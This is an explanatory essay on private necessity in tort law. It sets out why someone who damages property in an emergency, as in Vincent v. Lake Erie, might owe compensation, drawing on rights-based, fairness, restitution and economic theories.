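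The Talmud treats the person in danger differently from the rescuer. If a man fleeing someone who wants to kill him breaks a bystander's pots, he must pay for them, because he has saved himself with another person's property. A third man who breaks a bystander's pots while chasing the attacker to stop him owes nothing. Ernest Weinrib, whose account Christie cites, notes that the rescuer's exemption departs from the strict law. The Talmud explains the exemption by the fear that people would otherwise not save one another.

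The 1965 Restatement would make both the fleeing man and the rescuer pay for the pots. Christie would excuse both, although he mentions the Talmudic rule only in support of excusing rescuers. The first half of that rule contradicts his view, because it makes the fleeing man pay the bystander even though he was innocent and his life was in danger.

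## Why should someone who acted rightly have to pay?

People who owe damages have usually done something wrong. A driver who runs a red light and hits a parked car pays for the repairs because she ought to have stopped. But a skipper who ties up at a stranger's dock in a storm does what he ought to do, and most people would want him to do it again. If he made no mistake, it is hard to see what he has to put right.

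Damage to the dock does not by itself explain why the skipper should pay, because people suffer many losses that nobody has to compensate. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery across the street cannot recover the loss from her rival. Defenders of the American rule therefore need a further reason to make the skipper pay. They have appealed to the owner's rights, the wrong of acting without paying, the fair sharing of costs, and the skipper's gain.

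### A right that gives way

In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a child who will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach belongs to someone who is out of town and keeps it in a locked box on the back porch. Thomson thought a rescuer may break open the box and give the child the drug. In her terms, the rescuer infringes the owner's rights but does not violate them, because breaking the box is not wrong in the circumstances.

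Some people would say instead that the break-in is wrong but excusable. Thomson replied that a bystander who told the rescuer not to go ahead would be mistaken. An excuse also needs some basis, such as panic or provocation, but the rescuer may have weighed everything calmly. Other people would say that the owner only ever had a right that nobody break the box when no child's life depends on it. Thomson rejected this because the rescuer must afterwards offer to pay at least some of the cost, and she asked why the rescuer would owe anything if the owner had no right against the break-in.

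On this account, an emergency overrides the right, and the duty to pay is what remains of it. Joel Feinberg used the idea in 1978 to explain why a hiker who waits out a blizzard in a stranger's cabin for three days, eating the food and burning the furniture, acts rightly but must still pay. Jules Coleman applied it in 1992 to Hal, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin. According to Christie, Feinberg also suggested extending it well beyond property. If an attacker holds a child as a shield, and the person under attack unavoidably kills the child in self-defence, Feinberg suggested that the defender should pay compensation for the death. Most people would expect the attacker to pay, so infringing someone's right may not be enough to settle who should bear the cost.

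The main objection is that the argument is circular. Thomson infers the right from the duty to pay, then uses the right to explain the duty. Someone who thinks, as Christie does, that people need not pay for property they destroy to save a life has no reason to accept either the duty or the right. A defender could reply that many good explanations work this way. For example, a footprint is evidence that someone walked past, and someone having walked past explains the footprint. But this reply works only if nothing else explains the duty to pay equally well.

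Phillip Montague denied that a duty to compensate shows that anyone has infringed a right, and debated the point with Nancy Davis and Peter Westen in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 1984 and 1985. In *Rights, permission, and compensation* (1985), Davis defended the link, partly because it seems unfair to leave the cost with the person whose right gave way. Montague replied partly with an argument about people who act for someone else's benefit, which also appears in Spafford's *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (2025). In Thomson's example, the rescuer breaks the box but the child gets the drug. If the infringed right were the whole explanation, the rescuer would owe the money no matter who gained. Yet it seems at least as natural to ask the child's family to pay, which suggests that the benefit matters too.

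Montague's argument succeeds against the claim that the right explains everything, but it does not show that a right has no further effect once it is overridden. A dock owner may normally keep boats away and claim the cost of any damage they do. The storm gives the skipper a reason to override the owner's power to keep him away, but no reason to leave the owner with the repair bill, since he can pay it when the weather clears.

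Thomson considered a version of this idea in which the owner of the drug has two rights. One is a simple right that nobody break the box without consent. The other, more stringent, is a right that nobody break it without consent and then fail to repay some of the cost. The child's need overrides the first right but not the second. Thomson had no objection to this account, but it describes the result more than it explains it, because it leaves open why owners have the more stringent right.

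The idea would also limit what a rescuer may do. Thomson believed that anyone could snap an ordinary toothpick to save a life, even if its owner refused. But if the owner values the property immensely, and for no morally suspect reason, she thought the rescuer must leave it alone. One explanation could be that nobody could repay such a loss. Thomson preferred to say that a right becomes more stringent the more its holder values what it protects. Both explanations lead to a conclusion that is hard to accept when a child will die, and she admitted to considerable sympathy for people who would use or destroy the property anyway.

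At the end of the article, Thomson argued that the rescuer need not repay everything, because the owner should also bear a fair part of the burden of saving the child. Suppose it costs $300 to repair the box and replace the drug, and two people carried out the rescue. The owner and the two rescuers should each bear $100, so the rescuers pay the owner $200. Thomson therefore declined to call the payment compensation, although she had spoken of compensation in a lecture the year before, *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). Setting the amount by a fair division of the burden is awkward for the view that the debt is what remains of the right, because a right over the whole box would seem to require payment for the whole box.

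Spafford rejects the rights account altogether and arrives at a similar division of the cost. In one example, a computer glitch sends someone an email that appears to come from a friend and gives permission to do something. The recipient does it, and it costs the friend a great deal. He has wronged her, because she never gave permission, but he had every reason to believe she did. Spafford thinks it would be unfair for the recipient to bear the whole cost. He concludes that infringing a right does not by itself create a special duty to pay for the harm, and that when neither person is to blame, they should split the cost equally. The recipient may also owe an apology.

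The recipient of the email made an innocent mistake, whereas the hiker knows nobody has given her permission and breaks in for her own sake. Someone could therefore accept that the recipient should pay only half and still think the hiker should pay in full. Spafford's example is a stronger objection to the general rule that every infringement creates a debt than to the narrower claim that people who knowingly use a stranger's property should pay for it.

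### The wrong of acting without paying

Under Francis Bohlen's account of the incomplete privilege (1926) and Robert Keeton's idea of conditional fault (1959), the skipper may use the dock, and even damage it, as long as he compensates the owner. He need not have infringed anything to owe compensation, and he is at fault only if he doesn't pay. Similarly, a customer at an unattended farm stall with an honesty box may take a dozen eggs, but does wrong if he leaves no money. On this view, a skipper who pays has done nothing wrong, so there is no puzzle about what his wrong was.

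The farmer, however, chose the terms of the stall, while Putnam never offered his dock on any terms. The law imposes the condition of payment on both the owner and the skipper, and it could instead have let boats shelter without charge. Saying that it is wrong to act without paying comes close to restating the rule that the skipper must pay. Also, a failure to pay afterward cannot make a lawful break-in wrongful.

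The legal philosophy article *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) gives a better answer to the difficulty about timing. It argues that neither infringed rights nor broken duties not to harm can explain why some harms create a duty to compensate. It proposes a single duty "not to harm or to compensate for harm done", which a person can meet in either way. A library imposes this kind of duty when it requires members to return a book or pay for it. A member who loses a book and pays for it never broke the rule, even on the day she lost the book. Similarly, a hiker who breaks a window in January has not yet breached any duty. If she refuses to pay in March, she breaches her duty then, and the break-in remains lawful.

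But an either-or duty to avoid damaging property or pay for the damage cannot always apply. If it did, a vandal who smashed a dock for fun and posted the owner a cheque would have met it. Outside an emergency, people have a duty not to damage the dock, whether or not they pay. The emergency must therefore replace that duty with the either-or duty, and a critic will ask why it doesn't remove the duty altogether.

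A hiker with no money raises another problem for the either-or duty, because she can meet it only by staying outside and freezing. A defender of the duty could let her pay later, like the starving man in *Vincent*. If she never has any money, it is better to say that her need excuses her from paying than that she should have stayed in the snow.

Bohlen and Keeton are therefore persuasive about where the wrong lies if the skipper refuses to pay, and they explain how he can act lawfully and still owe a debt. They do not fully explain why he must pay at all, and many of their successors have turned to fairness for an answer.

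### Who should bear the cost of the storm?

Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, agrees that the wrong lies in saving the ship at the dock owners' expense without repairing the damage. He thinks necessity extinguished the dock owners' right to exclude the ship, so no part of that right remains to support the debt. He argues that the shipping company should pay because whoever benefits from a choice should also bear its costs.

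The company owned the ship, so at first it bore most of the risk from the storm. By holding the ship against the dock, the crew moved part of that risk onto the dock's owners. If the company could keep its ship and leave them with a $500 repair, it would gain by making them poorer. Keating objects only to leaving the loss with the dock's owners. He does not criticise the crew, who acted reasonably and so were not negligent.

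Spafford discusses Loren Lomasky's related argument that the cabin owner should not have to pay for the hiker's break-in because it advances only the hiker's plans. A strength of this argument is that it would appeal even to someone with no theory of rights, because people who share a taxi don't usually expect a passer-by to contribute to the fare.

Spafford objects that the benefit may not belong to the hiker alone. He favours luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off unless their own choices justify a difference. Suppose two blameless people are equally well off until one does something that gains him $1,000 and costs the other $200. On Spafford's view, the first $200 of the gain should make up the loss and the two should split the remaining $800. The person who lost $200 ends up $400 better off, so there is nothing further to compensate. But this objection only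 affects the argument for someone who accepts a general duty to pool gains, and few people who want the hiker to pay for the window would also expect her to share her other good fortune with the cabin's owner. The example also works better for money than for survival, because the hiker cannot give the owner half of her survival.

The rescuer who gains nothing poses a more serious difficulty for Keating. If benefits and costs belong together, the cyclist who breaks a gate to save a farmer's barn should owe nothing, and the farmer should pay for the gate. But the 1965 Restatement makes the cyclist pay. Keating's argument, which supports the shipowner's debt and not the cyclist's, may still be better than that rule, since even Bohlen and Keeton had doubts about making rescuers pay.

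Keating's argument also depends on who bore the risk at the start. Justice Lewis, dissenting in *Vincent*, thought the dock owners had accepted the risk of storm damage when they agreed to let a steamship unload there. If he was right, the steamship company shifted no risk onto them that night. Keating's assumption that the ship's owner bore the risk at the start is much safer for strangers with no agreement, such as Ploof and Putnam.

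Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that people should recover for harm from a risk greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft flying near each other each put the other at risk of a collision, so neither pilot should pay unless one was careless. If an aircraft falls on a house, the homeowner should recover without proving carelessness, because the house poses no danger to aircraft. Fletcher uses the same reasoning to explain why people pay for the harm their wild animals do but not for the ordinary risks of keeping a pet, since most of their neighbours have pets, children or friends who create similar risks.

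Fletcher thinks the shipping company should pay because a ship tied up in a storm may damage the dock, while the dock poses no comparable risk to the ship. He contrasts this with two sailors who tie their boats to the same buoy in rough weather. Each boat may scrape the other, so neither sailor should have to pay for ordinary damage. When everyone imposes the same risk on everyone else, a rule that people must always pay would only replace the risk of damage to one's own boat with the risk of having to pay for damage to someone else's.

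The comparison depends on how long a period one considers. On a single night, the hiker imposes a risk on the cabin owner but faces none in return. But in remote country where many people own cabins and travel on foot, someone whose cabin is used one year may need another person's the next. Over several years the risks could balance, as they do between the sailors at the buoy, and Fletcher's principle would then seem to favour free shelter. Considering a longer period would not have helped Ploof, because his family owned no land and Putnam was never likely to need a dock of theirs.

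Fletcher's second requirement, that the risk be unexcused, is harder to apply. Someone who imposes a one-sided risk should not have to pay if he has an excuse, meaning that there is no fair basis for distinguishing him from other people. The captain of the *Reynolds* did what any sensible captain would have done, so it isn't clear why he has no excuse, but Fletcher treats *Vincent* as a case of unexcused risk. Perhaps this is because the captain had a real choice between endangering the company's property and endangering someone else's, unlike a person who could not have known of a danger.

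Richard Epstein bases his argument on that choice. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), he asks what would have happened if the company had owned both the ship and the dock. It would have had to decide which to risk, and would have borne the loss either way. Epstein sees no reason why the company should escape the loss just because someone else owned the dock. He argues more generally that people who cause harm should ordinarily pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. Christie notes that Epstein uses *Vincent* to show that liability does not always depend on improper conduct.

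But the example works equally well in the other direction. If the dock owners had owned both ship and dock, they too would have borne the loss, so the example does not show which of two separate owners should bear it. Epstein's best answer to this objection is that only the company had a choice. Its crew could keep the ship at the dock or cast it off, while *Ploof* suggests that the dock owners could not lawfully have untied it. It is fair for the side that made the decision to pay for the damage, especially when the law bars the other side from interfering.

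That answer does not require Epstein's wider theory, which would also make a careful driver pay for a crash that nobody could have prevented. Many people who think the company should pay would not accept that result. They can rely instead on the crew's decision to use someone else's property, which distinguishes the night at Duluth from an ordinary accident. Epstein's example is also relevant to whether the captain will choose well between the ship and the dock, but its appeal to fairness does not depend on how captains respond to having to pay.

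### Gain without wrongdoing

The law sometimes requires people to pay even when they have done nothing wrong. If a bank puts $500 into the wrong account by mistake, for example, the account holder must ordinarily give it back. Klimchuk, in *Necessity and Restitution* (1999), and Ernest Weinrib, in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), place the shipowner's debt in the same area of law. On this view, the company saved its ship by using up part of the dock, and would be unjustly enriched if it kept that benefit without paying. Fletcher similarly thinks the judges in the Minnesota case saw the damage as an implicit transfer of wealth from the dock owners to the company, which the company had to correct.

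This explanation avoids most of the trouble about rights and wrongs, but it raises a question about the amount. If the company owes money because it gained, one would expect the amount to depend on how much it gained. If the ship was worth $50,000, the company might seem to have gained all or a good part of that, yet it paid only $500, the cost of the damage.

The best answer is that the company already owned the ship. The dock owners provided a night's protection and $500 worth of dock. Similarly, a skipper who burns a neighbour's firewood to keep his engine from freezing has received only the firewood from the neighbour, however glad he is to still have the engine.

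The skipper also avoided whatever price the owner might have charged him. An owner who was free to refuse could have demanded almost the whole value of a boat that would otherwise sink, but necessity removes the owner's power to refuse and therefore the power to set a price. So the skipper keeps nothing that belongs to the owner when he pays less than he would have agreed to in desperation. This is a good reason to measure the debt by the owner's loss.

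A theory based on gain works less well for a fair mooring fee. If a night's mooring normally costs $10, a skipper who shelters for free saves $10, even if he does not damage the dock. The theory seems to require him to pay that $10, but the American rule does not. A defender could say that an owner who has no power to exclude the boat also has no power to charge for access. That is plausible, but the result then depends on which of the owner's rights survive the emergency, a question the appeal to gain was supposed to avoid.

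Failed attempts are harder to explain if the debt rests on gain. If the farmer breaks his neighbour's gate and empties the neighbour's extinguisher but the barn burns down anyway, he has saved nothing, yet the law still requires him to pay $360. A defender of the gain view could reply that the farmer did receive the contents of the extinguisher and used them for his own purposes, just as a person who burns a neighbour's coal in a failed effort to save a greenhouse has still had the coal. This is persuasive for the extinguisher but much less so for the gate, which the farmer did not use up or take away. Counting the broken gate as a $300 gain to the farmer would only relabel the neighbour's loss.

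Unjust enrichment therefore gives a convincing explanation of why people must pay for the food, fuel and medicine they use, but a weaker one of why they must pay for the windows and docks they break. This difference may also be the best support for Christie's view that people who save a life must pay for what they consume but not for what they destroy.

### When a life is saved

Most of these theorists developed their arguments with *Vincent* in mind, a dispute over the cost of saving a ship. The table shows what each account implies when the hiker breaks into the cabin to save her own life, and when a rescuer breaks in to save a stranger.

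| Account | Hiker saves herself | Rescuer saves a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Probably pays part of the cost | Pays part of the cost |
| Feinberg and Coleman | Pays | Pays |
| Bohlen and Keeton | Pays | Doubtful |
| Keating | Pays | The stranger should pay |
| Fletcher | Depends on whether danger to life is an excuse | Depends on the same question |
| Epstein | Pays | Pays |
| Klimchuk and Weinrib | Pays for what she used | The stranger should pay |

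Feinberg and Coleman built their accounts around a person whose life is in danger, so they set out to explain, among other things, why that person must pay. Epstein's argument also requires the hiker to pay, because she chose to break the window, whatever she hoped to save. If benefits and costs should go together, it would be strange to exempt the hiker, who received the greatest benefit, even though Keating writes about a company that profits from using a dock and it is odd to say that a hiker profits from staying alive.

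Fletcher's account is the least certain basis for requiring payment. A person about to freeze to death has a much stronger claim to an excuse than a company about to lose a ship, because almost anyone in her position would break the window. If she can't fairly be distinguished from other people, she would owe nothing under Fletcher's second requirement. Thomson gives a different reason to reduce the debt. She thinks it would be indecent for an owner to withhold a drug that costs him little and would save a child, so he should bear some of the cost.

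The theories therefore give little support to Christie, who finds almost no precedent for making people pay when they destroy property to save a life. Nearly all the reasons for making the shipowner pay apply to the hiker too. Treating the two differently requires a further reason, and the most promising is Thomson's suggestion that property owners have a duty to help. If that duty requires them to bear part of the cost, it is fair to ask why they shouldn't bear all of it.

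### Helping without charge

Stephen Sugarman of Berkeley, who published an article on necessity in 2005, thinks someone who acted rightly should have to pay. He had argued since the 1980s that social insurance should replace personal injury law, and he doubted that lawsuits distribute losses fairly. *Stephen Sugarman and the World of Responsibility for Injurious Conduct* (Rabin, 2021) reports that virtually all the other scholarship on *Vincent* supports making the shipowner pay.

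In *Innocent trespass*, an email discussion among lawyers, Sugarman (2006) wrote that nobody has convincingly justified making people pay when they were not at fault. In the society he would like to live in, he said, people would welcome those in distress without expecting payment. He made an exception for someone who breaks into a pharmacy for medicine, because a pharmacist's role is to help people for a fee.

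Rabin quotes a passage from Sugarman's long article that criticises owners who later ask for money. Sugarman thinks that someone who happens to be in a position to rescue a fellow citizen should welcome the chance to show commitment to helping others. In his view, an owner who sues afterwards shows that he would not have wanted to give freely what the other person needed, and tries to force his loss on someone who was in trouble.

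Sugarman's scepticism about liability without fault has some support from the Third Restatement's drafters, whom Simons (2009) quotes as accepting that there is "no single theory for strict liability in tort". Their chapter on strict liability covers dangerous activities such as blasting, straying livestock, and wild or dangerous animals, so it has no direct bearing on necessity. But if scholars cannot agree on why people should pay for damage from blasting, it is less surprising that they cannot agree on why people should pay for damaging a dock out of necessity.

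There are good reasons to make the shipowner pay, even without a single theory that explains why. The company made the choice, kept the benefit and imposed a risk on the dock owners that they did not impose on it. Any one of these facts might not be enough on its own. A careful driver also makes choices and benefits from driving, and we don't make her pay for every accident. But in *Vincent* all three facts support making the company pay, and none of them gives the dock owners a reason to bear the loss.

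Sugarman's belief in helping people is more appealing when the one in need is a freezing hiker than when it is a steamship company. Even for the hiker, a duty to help does not determine who should pay. Someone may have a duty to lend a neighbour a car to reach the hospital and still expect him to replace the petrol. The food in the cabin is also hard to call a gift when the owner was fifty miles away and had no say. And the rule would apply to poor owners as well as rich ones, so if a wealthy yachtsman sheltered at a fisherman's dock and destroyed it, the fisherman would bear the loss unless the yachtsman chose to pay.

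The Canadian torts scholar Lewis Klar objected mainly to judges imposing Sugarman's values on everyone. Klar (2006) imagined a hiker with $300 boots and a BMW at the head of the trail who hadn't checked the weather or brought a phone. He said he would feed and shelter stranded hikers for free if he owned a cabin, as long as they were reasonable. But he wanted that to be his own decision, or one made by elected representatives whom voters can remove. If judges may make cabin owners provide free food because sharing is good, he asked, may they also make drivers pick up stranded motorists, or make everyone give a fifth of their income to charity?

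Sugarman has a fair answer to part of this. Courts do not usually move a loss from one person to another unless someone was at fault, so a judge who turns down the cabin owner's claim could say he is only leaving the loss where it fell. On that view, the judge who orders payment without fault needs a special mandate. Klar's hiker was also careless, and a judge could make him pay for that reason without deciding anything about careful hikers.

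That answer is weaker where judges have already taken away the owner's right to refuse. Before *Ploof*, Putnam could have claimed a right to keep boats off his dock. The Vermont court held that he had to leave the sloop there during the storm. A court that then denied him the cost of repairs would be responsible for both the loss of his right to refuse and the repair bill. Ordering the boat's owner to pay keeps the intrusion as small as the emergency allows, which fits Klar's concern about judges better than free shelter does. Klar would accept a legislature's right to choose free shelter, though Germany's legislature chose to require payment in section 904 of its Civil Code.

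## Does a duty to pay lead to better decisions in emergencies?

Epstein's imaginary owner of both ship and dock would choose whichever loss was smaller, so economists can use him as a standard for judging the decision. When the ship and the dock have different owners, the person who decides may ignore the part of the loss that falls on somebody else. The economic argument for payment, unlike the arguments from rights and fairness, is about future behavior. On this argument, a shipowner who must pay for damage to the dock has the same reason to protect it as he would if it were his own.

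### Property rules and liability rules

Much of this work starts from a distinction in Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) between two ways of protecting what a person owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without the owner's agreement if he pays the value that a court or other public body sets, even if the owner says he would have wanted more.

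The same thing can be protected by a property rule in one situation and a liability rule in another. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a property rule protects a house against a private buyer, but only a liability rule protects it against a government that takes it by eminent domain. American law treats a dock similarly. On a calm day, a skipper needs the dock owner's permission and must accept the owner's price. In a storm, the owner cannot refuse under *Ploof*, and a court can set the price under *Vincent*.

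If the law always used liability rules, someone would have to put a value on what each owner lost. Calabresi and Melamed describe a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when several neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. A court can't easily tell whether he is holding out for more money or is attached to the place. Smith, in *Property and Property Rules*, thinks this difficulty explains why property rules predominate in the law even though many academics prefer liability rules. Property varies in ways that matter economically but are hard for an official to identify and value.

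Scholars still dispute whether property rules or liability rules work better when the parties can bargain easily. *Optional Law in Property* describes a long series of articles arguing that some liability rules do better even then, and replies from property scholars that the examples in those articles are not really property law. Hylton (2011), in *Property Rules and Defensive Conduct in Tort Law Theory*, favours property rules where bargaining is easy, after counting the steps owners take to defend their property. If anyone could use a dock in fine weather by paying a price set by a court, an owner who valued his privacy above that price would spend money on gates and guards. The case for a liability rule in a storm therefore depends on how badly bargaining works during one.

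### Bargaining in a storm

Bargains often fail because too many people have to agree. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for a bigger share of the extra $2 million, the total price rises above $10 million and the sale fails.

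A boat at a dock has the opposite problem, because there is only one buyer and one seller. Suppose a shipowner who casts off has a one in five chance of losing a $50,000 ship, an average loss of $10,000, while staying would do $500 of damage to the dock. (These figures, and the others about boats and docks in this section, are invented.) Any price for staying between $500 and $10,000 would leave both owners better off. But no rival dock is near enough to bring the price down, and the ship may be wrecked before the owners agree how to divide the $9,500 gain.

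The dock owner also doesn't know how much the shipowner stands to lose. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that casting off would cost $10,000 or $2,000. If he asks for $1,900, every shipowner will accept, and he will clear $1,400 after repairing the dock. If he asks for $9,900, only half will accept, but he will clear $9,400 from each of them, an average of $4,700 per ship. A dock owner who cares only about money will therefore ask for $9,900. Half of the ships will then leave, each with an expected loss of $2,000, although staying would have done only $500 of damage to the dock.

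Even if the parties reach a bargain, a court may not enforce it. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, an English case of 1903, the master of a tug demanded £1,000 "or no rope" from a ship in danger. The ship's master agreed, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. If a judge will set the price anyway, bargaining over it seems to add little.

Often there is nobody to bargain with. Putnam had not visited his island for seven years, and the owner of a mountain cabin is usually away when a hiker needs it.

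### Four rules for the same storm

If the owners can't reach an agreement, the shipowner's choice depends on the legal rule. The law could ban him from using the dock without consent, let him use it without paying for damage, or let him use it but make him pay for damage. It could also excuse him from paying only if a court later finds that staying was reasonable. The table compares these rules when casting off would cost him an average of $10,000 in one storm and $300 in a milder one. In both storms, staying does $500 of damage to the dock.

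| Rule | Casting off would cost $10,000 | Casting off would cost $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Casts off, and the shipowner loses $10,000 | Casts off, and the shipowner loses $300 |
| Free use | Stays, and the dock owner loses $500 | Stays, and the dock owner loses $500 |
| Use with payment | Stays, and the shipowner pays $500 | Casts off, and the shipowner loses $300 |
| Free use if reasonable | Stays, and the dock owner loses $500 | Casts off, and the shipowner loses $300 |

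If the shipowner obeys a ban, it wastes $9,500 in the severe storm, because he gives up $10,000 to prevent $500 in damage. If his only penalty for staying were a bill for the damage, the ban would have the same effect as a duty to pay. It therefore needs stronger enforcement, such as punitive damages or the dock owner's right to untie the ship. Christie would keep such a ban where only property is in danger.

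Free use gives the right result in the severe storm but wastes $200 in the mild one, because the shipowner has no reason to accept a $300 loss when staying costs him nothing. The dock owner could in theory pay him between $300 and $500 to leave, but they would have to agree on that during the storm too.

The payment rule and the reasonableness rule both lead to the smaller loss in each storm. Under the reasonableness rule, a shipowner who would save $300 by staying leaves, because he expects a court to find staying unreasonable and charge him $500. In the severe storm he stays under either rule, and the only difference is that the dock owner bears the $500 under the reasonableness rule and the shipowner bears it under the payment rule.

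Justice Lewis's dissent in *Vincent* and the Canadian decision about the coal ship in Newfoundland come close to the reasonableness rule, because in both the result depended on whether the captain had taken proper care. On these figures, captains would act the same way under Lewis's approach as under O'Brien's. Anyone who prefers O'Brien's approach on economic grounds must therefore show that requiring payment leads to better decisions when the figures are less clear-cut.

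The American rule makes the shipowner pay, but it also limits the privilege to cases where using the dock is reasonable. In the mild storm he would probably have no privilege, so the dock owner could send him away.

Hylton (2012) argues in *The Economics of Necessity* that the doctrine gives a possessor the same incentive as society to defend his property against an invasion. In the severe storm, a dock owner who untied the ship would save $500 and cost the shipowner $10,000. If he must pay for the wreck, as Putnam had to, he will leave the ship tied. A right to compensation for damage to the dock strengthens that incentive, because he then gains nothing by untying the ship.

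### What courts have to know

To apply the payment rule, a court needs to know only how much harm the ship did to the dock. Under the reasonableness rule, the court must also decide what the ship was worth and how likely it would have been to sink if it had left, although it never did leave.

American lawyers often describe this second kind of inquiry with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is careless for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In the severe storm, the precaution of casting off costs $10,000 and prevents only $500 of damage, so a careful captain may stay. According to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, some critics doubt that judges and juries have the information to make such comparisons. The article goes further, arguing that the formula is the wrong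 test in a large class of tort cases, even if courts apply it fairly accurately and care only about efficiency.

Court mistakes under the reasonableness rule lead shipowners to stay too often. In the mild storm, suppose a shipowner thinks there is an even chance that a court will wrongly excuse him. Staying then costs him an average of $250, less than the $300 he would lose by leaving, so he stays. He will do so whenever he thinks the chance of being excused is above 40 per cent. The opposite mistake matters less. A shipowner who fears that a court will wrongly blame him in the severe storm still stays, because he would owe at most $500.

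A court can also make mistakes under the payment rule. If it valued the damage to the dock at $200, the shipowner would stay in the mild storm and do $500 of damage to avoid a $300 loss. Such an error is unlikely for a dock, since a carpenter's bill is good evidence of the harm, but it is a serious possibility for a family Bible or anything else that matters more to its owner than to a buyer. Smith's point about valuation is therefore a reason to be cautious about letting people destroy such things and pay what a court says they are worth, even in an emergency.

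Another advantage of requiring payment for ordinary property is that the shipowner, who knows his boat and is at the scene, makes the comparison himself. Calabresi and Melamed recommend this more generally. When nobody is certain whether a benefit is worth its cost, they say the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the two.

A duty to pay requires a transfer of money after every storm that damages a dock. If the parties spend $300 on legal fees to transfer $500, and the captain would have stayed anyway, the $300 hasn't improved any decision. The reasonableness rule might avoid some claims, because a dock owner with a hopeless case may not sue, but the cases that did reach court would take longer to try. It isn't obvious which rule would cost less to run.

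### Before the storm

The captain's choice at the dock is the last of several decisions. Someone had earlier decided to send the ship out in late November.

Suppose a late-season trip would earn a shipowner $40 more than leaving his boat in port. There is a one in ten chance that a storm will force him to shelter at a stranger's dock and do $500 of damage, so the trip costs dock owners an average of $50. If he has to pay for the damage, he stays in port. Under the reasonableness rule he sails, even though the trip costs dock owners more than it earns him, because he knows he would owe nothing for sheltering reasonably. Here the two rules no longer lead to the same conduct, because a court that looks only at what he did in the storm does not consider whether the trip was worth making.

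Shavell (2018) makes this kind of argument about dangerous activities generally. American courts usually impose strict liability only for uncommon ones, such as blasting. He argues that common dangerous activities, such as hunting, construction and running railways, therefore tend to cause too much harm, and that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

The argument is sound for boats, but the effect may be small. If a trip carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $500 of damage to a stranger's dock, a duty to pay adds only 50 cents to the trip's expected cost. The shipowner already has much stronger reasons to avoid a storm, since he could lose the ship and drown. Payment matters more to someone who expects to rely on other people's property regularly, such as a carrier who saves money by having no safe berth of its own.

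A duty to pay can also worsen the decisions dock owners make before a storm. Suppose a $100 brace would prevent $300 of the damage. An owner who expects the shipowner to pay for all the damage has no reason to buy the brace. Under the reasonableness rule he would buy it, because he would bear the loss himself. Courts could respond by refusing compensation for damage that ordinary maintenance would have prevented, but the Restatement's exception for owners whose own wrong caused the danger does not clearly cover a dock that is merely weak. Still, most docks need to be sound for everyday use, so few owners would neglect one because a shipowner might pay for the damage.

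Requiring dock owners to shelter boats without compensation might also discourage people from having docks at all. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), argued that penalising people who fail to rescue could backfire, because potential rescuers might avoid places where someone could need them. A strong swimmer, for example, could choose a quieter beach. Similarly, someone who owns a dangerous stretch of shore might remove his dock's mooring posts, or never build a dock, if he had to shelter every boat and pay for the damage himself. Compensation for the damage removes that reason for not having a usable dock.

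However, the duty to pay does not reward the dock owner for providing shelter. In the severe storm, the dock saves the shipowner $9,500 after he pays for repairs, and the dock owner receives none of it. Under maritime salvage law, by contrast, people who voluntarily save ships or cargo can earn a reward above their costs, which gives them a reason to be ready. A similar reward for dock owners might produce a few more refuges on empty coasts. But most people build docks for their own boats or business, and a larger bill would deter some captains from taking shelter they need. Requiring payment only for the harm done is probably a reasonable compromise.

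### People who cannot pay, and people who would pay anything

A duty to pay influences only people who expect to pay. Suppose the shipowner in the mild storm has only $200. He stays, because he can lose no more than $200 by staying and leaving would cost him $300, even though the dock suffers $500 of damage. Insurance can have a similar effect. If his insurer covers damage to docks but not to his ship, he has little reason to leave unless the insurer raises his premiums afterwards or makes him pay the first part of each claim.

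In the severe storm, the shipowner rightly stays at the dock even though he is too poor to pay. The dock owner goes uncompensated, which is unfair to him, but the decision to stay wastes nothing that night. Limiting the privilege to people with money would be a mistake, because the poorest sailors would then have to cast off when the danger was greatest.

When a life is at stake, the duty to pay hardly affects the main choice. A hiker who will freeze outside breaks into the cabin whether the window costs her $200 or nothing. The prospect of a bill could still affect how much damage she does. She might break a small pane instead of the door, and burn the firewood before the furniture. It could also make her check the forecast before she sets out, though if the fear of freezing doesn't, a $200 bill probably won't either. The economic case for payment is therefore strongest for steamships and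 weakest for stranded hikers, and anyone who thinks the hiker should pay in full must rely mainly on fairness or rights.

Money is also a poor measure of what is at stake when one person is much richer than the other. Calabresi and Melamed point out that what people will pay depends on how much they have, so a result that is efficient under one distribution of wealth may not be under another. A captain who compares a $50,000 yacht with a $500 dock will save the yacht, even if the dock is a fisherman's whole livelihood, but payment at least lets the fisherman rebuild.

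### Saving someone else's property

The 1965 Restatement requires rescuers to pay, which is the hardest part of the American rule to defend on economic grounds. The cyclist who saves the farmer's barn does what a single owner of the barn, the gate and the extinguisher would want. But if he considers only his own interests, he will let the barn burn to avoid the $360 bill.

Letting the cyclist act without paying would remove that deterrent, but nobody would have a financial reason to spare the gate. A careless rescuer might wreck a $5,000 gate to save a $1,000 shed. If the farmer, who gained from the rescue, pays for the gate, the cyclist can help without fearing for his savings. Making the cyclist pay first and recover the money from the farmer would reassure him less, because few passers-by know the law of restitution. The cyclist still has to judge whether saving the barn justifies damaging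 the gate, because the farmer is absent. A court could make him pay if he judged unreasonably, which would give him some reason to be careful without charging him for a sensible rescue.

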